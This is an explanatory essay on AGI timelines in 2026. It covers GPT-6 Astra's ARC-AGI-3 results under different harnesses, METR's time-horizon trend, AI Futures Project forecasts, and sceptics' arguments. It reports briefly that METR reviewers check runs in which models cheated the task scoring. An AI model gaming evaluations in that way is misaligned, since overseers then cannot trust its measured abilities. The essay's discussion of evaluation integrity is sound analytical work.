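OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The company did not officially call the model AGI, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Gizmodo noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier in the year that AGI was "not a super useful term".

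Much of the argument that followed concerned ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The games therefore test flexibility, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues say ordinary benchmarks miss, better than an exam on known material does. People can solve every game, and the foundation tested about 500 members of the public to find out how many actions they need. A model's score depends on how much it completes and how few actions it takes compared with people.

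ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports very different scores for the same model depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it can remember between moves. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. It scored 99.9%, at lower cost, in the "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed. Memory mattered more than extra thinking, since Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result in the standard harness.

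In July, before Astra came out, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) complained that the standard harness kept a model's past moves and brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise a long history instead of dropping the start, the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

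OpenAI's complaint is reasonable, since human players remember why they made their last move. ARC Prize reasonably replies that a shared harness allows fair comparison between companies and leaves each model to decide what to write down. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The standard result is more useful for comparing Astra with other models, and the adapter result is more useful for judging what a developer can build with it.

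OpenAI's launch table compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. On the standard harness, which Sol used, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for a single generation of models.

Astra's score of 62.7% is not obviously below human level either. People can solve all the games, but many use more actions than the benchmark's reference player, and OpenAI estimated in July that the average human tester would score 48%. The comparison is rough because that estimate accompanied results on the public games, while Astra's score comes from a semi-private set. In the adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels.

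ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the games, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of life. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted in Information Age, similarly says they measure fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only one part of AGI. Efficiency also depends on whether one counts actions or money. Astra used few actions, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to cover about 1,470 human attempts at a game at the rate ARC Prize paid its testers, before bonuses.

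Another near-perfect score gives a further reason not to rely much on the 99.9%. Strands Agents, which makes its own harness, reported 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim and may concern a different set of games. If it holds up, a model that almost nobody had hailed as the arrival of AGI can achieve a near-perfect score.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, one of the three who had answered the *Nature* commentary, at first gave Astra some credit, saying that several reports suggested "a genuine advance" (quoted by gleem in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). When Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September, Marcus objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang defined nothing, but accuses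 Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped to write the Hendrycks definition and now relied on ten requirements from a bet, some of which look more like requirements for superintelligence.

The criticism has some merit, but Marcus can doubt Huang without relying on the stricter list. The definition Marcus helped write requires a score of 100%, and in August the latest score on its website was GPT-5's 57%.

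### General capability with a narrow function

Some people accept that today's models have broad abilities but still call their function narrow. On this view, a language model only continues sequences of data, and its many skills are by-products of doing that well. It can't teach itself to handle a new kind of input, and it has no picture of the world to help it work out what has gone wrong, so a person has to step in when something unexpected happens. For example, if a part falls off a conveyor belt and rolls under a table, a machine with a narrow function keeps grasping at empty air, while one with a general function would notice, look for the part, put it back and carry on.

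The phrase "only continues sequences" proves little by itself. We could also say that a brain only sends signals to muscles and glands, but that wouldn't tell us how many things its owner can do. The objection is more useful as a set of predictions about where models will fail, and Astra's record in the games is relevant to some of those predictions.

In its notes, Astra reduced each game to symbols for the objects, their positions and the rules connecting them. In a separate trial where it could also write and run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze full of guards, added rules for combat and for moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. That looks a lot like the picture of the world that such models supposedly lack. But unlike a game, whose rules stay the same, a factory can go wrong in ways that nobody has listed.

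Objections based on one failed task tend to become outdated quickly. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd argued that leading models couldn't even beat Pokémon, a children's game that takes days but is much more neatly defined than most office work. By July 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol beat *Pokémon FireRed*. Todd also says that models are worse than human experts at novel research and at running a company. Those gaps may last longer, although most people can't do either.

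The objection has held up best on learning. Its supporters want general AI to cope with the unexpected in every task of every job, which no human can do. They could answer that a person can learn a great many jobs and get better at each one through experience. Astra's notes let it build on what it has found out, but OpenAI describes them as a way to preserve and retrieve text, not as a change in the network. Notes may be enough for a short game, but in a job that lasts months, the model would have to keep finding the right note among thousands and recognise when an old one no longer applied.

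## The view that general AI will follow within a few years

Many people who think today's models fall short of general AI expect the gaps to close by about 2030. The best-known of them run the companies that build the models, and they forecast different milestones.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI's internal goal was an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and admitted that the company might fail, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. OpenAI was still aiming for that date in September 2026. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has since 2001 given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to the AI Futures Project's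 *AI Futures Model* (2025). He calls human-level AI "minimal AGI". Greg Brockman said at Astra's launch that people looking back in a couple of years would probably decide that AGI was created "about this time", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

These predictions are about different events. Minimal AGI might be no better at AI research than an average person, and Altman's automated researcher might be useless at anything else. All the other predictions could come true years before anyone builds Amodei's "country of geniuses".

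The speakers also have a financial stake in these forecasts, because their companies need investors who believe something enormous is coming. Critics compare them with Elon Musk, who said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. They accuse Amodei of a similar habit. In 2023 he said that an AI that would seem like a generally well-educated human in an hour's conversation could be two or three years off, and in 2025 he said the country of geniuses was one or two years off at the earliest. A defender can answer that the later forecast is for a different task, and that doing original science is much harder than talking like an educated person. Legg's forecast is harder to dismiss as salesmanship, because he made it nine years before DeepMind existed.

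Another reply is that company leaders see systems before the public does. They do, but the head start can be short. Anthropic began using its model Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and released it on 7 April, six weeks later. Six weeks' notice helps in predicting the next model but not much in predicting what AI will be like in 2030. Insiders may also know about research results and about models that never come out, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned release OpenAI abandoned over safety concerns. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives company researchers' predictions a little weight. It reasons that if nobody at the companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the belief of some researchers that they can must be some evidence for it.

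### How to measure a time horizon

The main argument for short timelines relies on a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, so it doesn't require trusting anyone at an AI company. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

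METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. It pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The model then tries each task six times, with tools, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

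p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. For p to be 80%, (t/h)^b has to be one quarter. So if b were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of four hours.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Doing many short tasks doesn't give a model a long horizon, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Success "half the time" is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed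 results on the rest.

The table gives METR's series from GPT-4 onwards. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), which moved the series to a larger set of 228 tasks. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its current values differ somewhat. The figure for Opus 4.6 is reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
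| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

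The intervals widen because METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the limit of its ability, and few tasks were left that the best models failed. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks.

### Extrapolating the trend

The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on the starting year. METR's January 2026 figures give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the new set of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made growth between them look faster even though the models had not changed.

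A person works about 167 hours in a month. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings, because 16 × 2^3.4 is about 167. Starting from Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, the arithmetic gives these dates:

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Month-long tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 17-fold | early 2027 |
| 4 months | 8-fold | spring 2027 |
| 196 days (since 2019) | 3.6-fold | early 2028 |

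So even the slowest of the three trends reaches a month of work within two years. The argument appeals to people who distrust precise forecasts because being wrong about the doubling time by a factor of two moves the date by only a year.

Newer measurements fit the middle row best. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that METR's update puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. Growth from 16 hours in March to 40 hours in September is 1.3 doublings in five or six months, or a little over four months per doubling. But the 16 hours was a minimum, so growth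 may have been slower, and the update uses longer tasks than the earlier series. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 would reach a work-month around April 2027.

People who take the trend seriously disagree about how long the recent faster growth will last. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks the most likely cause of the speed-up is that companies began in 2024 to spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Companies can't keep multiplying that spending once it makes up most of the training budget, so in December 2025 he expected growth to slow towards its long-run rate. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, also expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, but still thought the current rate suggested a median of about three years to AGI.

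If METR's November figure is right, that slowdown had not yet arrived. For much of 2026, forecasters were revising their predictions toward faster progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, explains that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) reports a change from expecting slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 to expecting decidedly faster progress. One reason was that better supporting software seemed to improve results on very large tasks more than the author had thought.

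A model that completes half of all month-long programming tasks might still be poor at everything else, and METR expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Those who expect general AI soon therefore need a further argument, usually that AI good enough to take over programming will speed up AI research, and that the faster research will supply whatever is still missing.

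### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, best known for its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has turned this second step into a detailed model. The scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began, as his colleague Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

The model tracks *effective compute*, which is the computing power used to train the best AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company has ten times as many chips and its algorithms get three times as much out of each one, effective compute has grown thirtyfold. The forecasters estimate how fast computing power and the number of human researchers will grow. Software improves through research, which needs both labour and computing power for experiments. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, but better AI adds to the labour and so speeds up further research. Since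 many of the numbers are guesses, the forecasters give each a range, run many simulations with different values, and take the median date.

The first milestone is the *automated coder*. A leading AI company with one would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The model's exact test is whether the AI could use 5% of the company's computing power to do as much coding alone as the company's current staff could without AI.

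Until August 2026, the model estimated the date of this milestone by extending METR's trend to a required horizon at 80% reliability. The required horizon is a matter of judgment, and Kokotajlo used three working years until early 2026, when Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut it to one. This change has a fairly small effect on the date. If a 50% horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 corresponded to an 80% horizon of four hours, a working year of 2,000 hours was nine doublings away. At four months per doubling, AI would reach it in spring 2029. Requiring three years would add 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

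Whether the doublings get quicker matters far more. The AI Futures Project argues that they eventually must, because an AI that beats people at coding tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. If one doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40, months in total. In the project's model, each doubling takes less effective compute than the one before, rather than less time, but the effect is similar.

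The argument is reasonable about where the curve ends but is little help in predicting when it will depart from steady doubling. In December 2025 Kokotajlo found that assuming steady doubling, with his other settings unchanged, delayed his forecast for the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Using the recent four-month doubling time brought it back to 2030. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), points out that changing just one setting, how the difficulty of doublings changes, can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

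### From coding to everything else

An automated coder runs experiments faster but may be unable to judge which ones are worth running. This skill is part of *research taste*, which in the model means setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. The model's second milestone, the *superhuman AI researcher*, has the taste of the company's best human researcher and can do all AI research without people. How soon it arrives depends on how good the automated coder's taste already is, how quickly that taste improves, and how short the company is of computing power for experiments.

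After that, AI improves itself and passes three more milestones. The first is a *superintelligent AI researcher*, whose lead over the company's best researcher is twice that person's lead over the median one. The second is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the third is superintelligence. TED-AI is the project's nearest equivalent to general AI. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. TED-AI is close to Aguirre's "full" AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues set a much lower bar, a well-educated adult, so the intermediate stage would end sooner under their definition.

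In the model, self-improvement can speed up or slow down, depending on whether research taste improves faster than good ideas run out. With Lifland's settings in December 2025, if better taste was the only thing driving research speed, each doubling of that speed took 20% longer than the last in the median case, while in 38% of simulations the doublings got quicker. Computing power keeps growing either way, so the simulations range from superintelligence within months to a feedback loop that stalls until more chips arrive.

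The weakest step in the argument is the one from AI research to other work. The project acknowledges that its conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough. An AI could be superb at training other AIs and still lack something that a job requires, such as the ability to learn from experience over months. Kokotajlo takes this gap seriously. He distrusts most claims about what current methods can't do, because so many have proved wrong, but he considers continual learning and learning from little data plausible exceptions. He replies that AI research might not need either. A company could pool the experience of all its deployed agents, give them huge files of notes and update the network regularly. If that were enough to automate research, the automated researchers could then work on the missing abilities.

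### Two more ways to date the automated coder

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project stopped relying on time horizons alone, because it wasn't clear which horizon an automated coder needs or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group now gives most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals.

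Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. If the required uplift is 32, the full model's figure in its median case, the date is less than four months later.

Today's uplift is a bigger source of doubt. Kokotajlo regards 1.04, a figure based on a METR study, as something like a lower bound, while Anthropic's employees estimated their own average at 4 in April 2026. If the true figure is 1.04, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes 8.9 doublings. At the same rate, that would take until spring 2030. The rate is uncertain too, because it is based partly on surveys of employees' estimates of their own speed.

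The other new method uses revenue. So far, the leading developer's yearly revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much a company would earn when it first had an automated coder. They expect revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to five- to sevenfold. They acknowledge that revenue depends on things other than ability, such as how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

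All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies would be, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method. By the project's own account, they may have unconsciously favoured dates they already believed. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, although Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift figures.

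Kwa's model provides a more independent check, though he based it on the AI Futures model. He cut its 33 parameters to eight and left out time horizons. In his version, people do only the tasks that AI can't, so if AI can do a fraction f of the work, research labour goes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as far, which is twice as far at 50% and a hundred times as far at 99%. He also made three deliberately cautious assumptions: the horizon never accelerates by itself, AI never automates quite everything, and extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. The median simulation still reached 99% automation of AI research in 2032. The date moved past 2036 only when he assumed both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. But he spent only about 15 hours on the project, and he couldn't test the model against the past because AI automated very little research before 2025.

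### The current medians and their condition

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both cited METR's newer data and their own shorter estimates of its doubling time. Their medians for expert-level general AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. Lifland's went from January 2035 to around mid-2033, three years after his median for the automated coder. In August both men moved their dates slightly earlier again, and Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI was then less than two and a half years away.

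Both are less certain than a single date suggests. In December 2025 Lifland saw a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. Their colleague Brendan Halstead used the model in August to estimate a 70% chance by January 2030, then lowered it to 60% because he thought the model was overconfident. The dates also depend on modelling decisions. When the project rebuilt its model in 2025, its median date for full coding automation moved later by three to five years, and the project attributes more of that change to better modelling than to new evidence about AI.

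Since August 2026, the forecasts have been explicitly conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, the forecasters had not settled whether to allow for governments or companies slowing development. The condition soon came into doubt, as OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn and several AI executives called for a slower pace. If such delays continue, general AI will probably arrive later than these medians.

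## The view that AI will stay at the intermediate stage for a decade or more

Forecasts of general AI by about 2030 assume that more computing power, more practice and automated research will supply whatever today's models lack. Some well-known researchers doubt this. Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and Gary Marcus think companies are building the wrong kind of system. Andrej Karpathy argued in 2025 that the approach was sound but would need about ten more years of work. Toby Ord, a philosopher, expects progress to slow because its inputs are running out.

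Most proponents of this view are less definite about dates than people assume. LeCun rules out human-level AI within five years, and Sutton's range starts at five years. But each of them names something that has to change before the intermediate stage can end, and those claims are easier to test than a date.

### Predicting what an action will do

LeCun, who helped invent the kind of neural network behind much of modern computer vision, says that language models lack a *world model*. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defined a world model as something that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state. An agent with a world model can plan by imagining several actions and choosing the one with the best predicted result. For example, a robot clearing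 a table could work out that pulling the cloth would bring down the glasses, without having to pull it first.

At Davos in January, LeCun said that training on text alone would never lead to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). His own systems learn from video, working at a more abstract level that corresponds better to objects and concepts instead of trying to predict every pixel. At the RAISE Summit that summer, he called language models useless for video and industrial sensors, and blamed this for the lack of domestic robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026).

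LeCun could be right about robots but wrong about general AI as most people define it, since the Hendrycks definition and the Levels of AGI grid both leave out physical skill. His argument applies to office work only if planning there also needs a kind of prediction that language models can't learn. The program that GPT-6 Astra wrote for an ARC-AGI-3 maze is some evidence against that, because it was a world model by LeCun's definition, though only of a tiny world with fixed rules. LeCun's argument would fail if a language model could watch video of an unfamiliar workshop and then plan a job there as well as a person.

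His view did not change during 2026. In April he said that at best we might be convinced within five years that we were on a good path to human-level AI. He has a stake in this view because his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models.

### Learning from experience

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has a different complaint: language models stop learning when their training ends. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his former student Javed base the complaint on what they call the big world hypothesis:

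1. The world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents.
2. So an agent can never hold a complete picture of the world and has to rely on rough approximations.
3. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in.
4. So an agent has to keep learning as it meets new parts.

On this view, companies can't avoid the problem by generating artificial training data. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Before anyone could generate useful data for it, an expert would have to work out what echolocating flight involves, whereas a drone that learned from experience could find out by flying. When the interviewer pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulators, Javed replied that engineers had to correct the simulators whenever the real world turned out differently.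 He wants agents to build and correct their own simulators.

That reply is a partial concession, because it implies that simulators work wherever somebody will pay enough engineers. If AI could do the engineers' work, the approach might extend to many more jobs. It would still fail for things nobody can simulate, such as what is going on in an investor's mind, to use Sutton's example.

Sutton is also less dismissive of current systems than his reputation suggests. In June 2026 he argued that discovery requires generating options, evaluating them and keeping the good ones, and that ordinary generative AI can't evaluate. But he credits some systems with "true discovery", including the coding agent Claude Code and DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof, according to The Decoder (*Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real*). In those systems, something outside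 the language model, such as a software test or a proof checker, evaluates the options.

In Shanghai that July, Sutton said general AI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years, according to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026). He also criticised people who treat a world model as a simulator of low-level physics, and said that such a model should answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" So the critics of language models don't agree on what to build instead. Like LeCun, Sutton now has a company whose success depends on his being right. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet against today’s* describes its aim as an agent with a trillion parameters that learns in real time on 20 watts.

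### Continual learning and its substitutes

Sutton wants AI that can keep building on earlier knowledge while in use, an ability usually called *continual learning*. A neural network's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron affects another. Training adjusts the weights, and the developer then freezes them and releases the model. During a conversation, the model can use whatever is in its context window, so it seems to learn. But its weights don't change, even if a user says it did a good job, and the next conversation starts with an empty window.

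The developer can't simply leave training switched on. A network spreads each piece of knowledge over many weights, and each weight helps to store many pieces, so training only on new material overwrites old knowledge. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says that researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" in toy networks more than 35 years ago, and that it still affects large language models. Brains avoid it because the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a training method he helped to develop.

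Developers have three main substitutes. The simplest is notes, which an agent writes for itself and looks up later. Notes work well for facts and instructions but less well for skills. An experienced nurse can often tell that a patient is getting worse before she can explain how she knows, and a trainee would not acquire that judgment by reading her notes.

A long context window lets a model retain its experience directly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presents the case for relying on this in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, before arguing against it. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become useful. A model that could hold six months of work in its context might become useful in the same way, without any change to its weights.

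The context also holds far more detail per token (a word or part of a word) than the weights do. Patel calculated that one version of Meta's Llama 3 model stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of its training text, but 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, roughly 35 million times as much. That is why a model answers questions about a book better when the relevant chapter is in its context.

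At the same 320 kilobytes per token, a million tokens take up 320 gigabytes. An agent that got through a million tokens every working day would accumulate about 40 terabytes in six months. Newer designs can use less space per token, so these amounts might fall a lot. Patel's deeper objection is that people compress what they learn, which helps them apply it elsewhere, while a context that only grows doesn't compress anything.

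Retraining does change the weights. A company can train the next version on records of its agents' work, mixing in older material to limit forgetting. But the new version comes weeks or months after the work it learns from, and all customers normally share one set of weights. A model trained this way on one firm's habits would either apply them at every other firm or lose them because training averages across firms. Karpathy has suggested giving each user a small set of additional weights, which would solve the sharing problem but not reduce the amount of data required.

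That amount may be the hardest part. Patel estimates that models are about a millionth as efficient as people at learning from data during training. Reinforcement learning makes up for this with huge numbers of attempts, so it needs tasks that a computer can reset and repeat. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a piece of software, but Amazon would block them if they all practised on its real checkout page. Patel thinks this is one reason why AI has been slower to master ordinary websites than programming. Engineers can get around the problem by building a copy of a shop's website, but they can't rerun an election or a court case a thousand times to see which argument made the difference.

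If this is right, the lack of continual learning blocks general AI because many jobs depend on knowledge that is private, changes often and has to be learned from a few cases. The argument would be wrong if an agent could start a job that no one had simulated and, using only notes and context, improve as much over six months as a new employee does. If an agent could improve that much only after someone found a way to update its weights safely, Sutton would have been right about the obstacle, but it would have been overcome.

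People who have studied the problem disagree about how hard it is. In mid-2025, Patel thought nobody would solve it within the next few years. That August, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that it was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas later predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In 2026, Patel still described it as the next big breakthrough.

### Rules and reliability

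Marcus objects that neural networks learn from resemblances between examples when they should learn the rule. In one of his early demonstrations, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it got the last digit wrong. A person would have understood the rule, "copy what you see", and applied it to any number.

Larger models are trained on far more examples, so fewer cases are new to them. On Marcus's account, they should still fail, often confidently, when a case is unlike anything in their training, and every job includes such cases. Small failures also add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't notice its mistakes has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%.

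A model would refute Marcus's view if it did as well on problems deliberately made unlike its training data as on familiar ones, and if its confidence fell when the evidence was weak. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are some evidence against him. But he has long wanted to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and Astra got some of its best results by writing a program, so he could also claim those results as support. In September 2026 he acknowledged that Astra might be a genuine advance but did not accept that it was AGI.

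### Karpathy's decade

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's Autopilot team, gave the best-known ten-year estimate in October 2025, in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*. He was estimating when one could hire an agent in place of an employee or an intern. He said current agents lacked continual learning, adequate computer use and sheer intelligence, among other things, and called the problems "tractable" but difficult. He based the estimate on intuition from about fifteen years of watching predictions in the field succeed and fail.

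Karpathy's evidence included his recent project nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that builds a small chatbot from scratch. Coding agents helped little with it. For example, he had written his own routine for synchronizing eight chips, and the agents kept trying to add the standard component he had deliberately left out. He agreed with Patel that this was one reason for his longer timelines, because AI research consists largely of writing code that nobody has written before.

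He also thought that reinforcement learning was a crude way to train models. If a model makes 100 attempts at a maths problem and three reach the right answer, training strengthens every step in those three attempts, including any mistaken ones. A person would go back over the work and decide which steps had helped.

Within three months Karpathy had changed his mind about the agents. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that he thought they had crossed a threshold of coherence in December. In February he wrote, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) reports that he joined the company in May to use its model Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from raw text. By October he was describing a small group of professionals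 who felt "the vertigo of the curve going vertical", while most saw only a modest benefit, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents that can tackle years*.

None of these statements includes a new date for general AI or a claim that continual learning has arrived. Still, his ten-year figure is now much weaker support for a long intermediate stage. He based it partly on agents' failure at original code, and he now works on having an AI help build its successors. His new job gives him a reason to be optimistic about Anthropic's models, but he changed his mind five months before he took it.

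### Running out of cheap gains

Developers turn computing power into better AI mainly through pretraining, reinforcement learning and letting the finished model think for longer. Ord thinks all three are becoming less cost-effective, and his argument doesn't require any ability to be out of reach. OpenAI reportedly used ten times as much computing power for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4 and was disappointed with the result. Reinforcement learning gets little information from each attempt, since a model may write thousands of words and receive a single score. Ord estimates that ten times as much reinforcement learning helps about as much as letting the model think for three times as long. Longer thinking improves results, but it adds to the cost of every use.

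Spending on reinforcement learning can't keep multiplying, as Kokotajlo also argued. If reinforcement learning costs a tenth as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training bill by only about 80%. Once the two cost the same, the next tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), Ord estimated that reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and that companies could afford another tenfold increase after that. By his estimate, that hundredfold increase would improve a model about as much as letting it think ten times as long. He also pointed out that the gains are limited to skills that a computer can check and that companies consider important enough to train.

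Ord therefore expected only a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". In October, Todd wrote in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the drivers of progress had all kept working so far, which is consistent with Ord's forecast. METR's finding that time horizons were still doubling every few months is also consistent with it, because Ord had warned that horizons might keep rising as companies spent more on each task. A better test is what AI can do for a fixed price. If that improves as fast in 2027 and 2028 as it did in 2026, Ord's forecast was wrong.

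AI could progress more slowly and still leave the intermediate stage within a decade. Suppose Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and doublings slowed from about every four months to once a year. AI would still reach tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours, in spring 2032. For that to take until late 2036, each doubling would have to take about 21 months. If doublings were faster than that, the stage would last a decade only if leaving it required some ability that long programming tasks don't measure, possibly continual learning.

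### Abilities that arrived anyway

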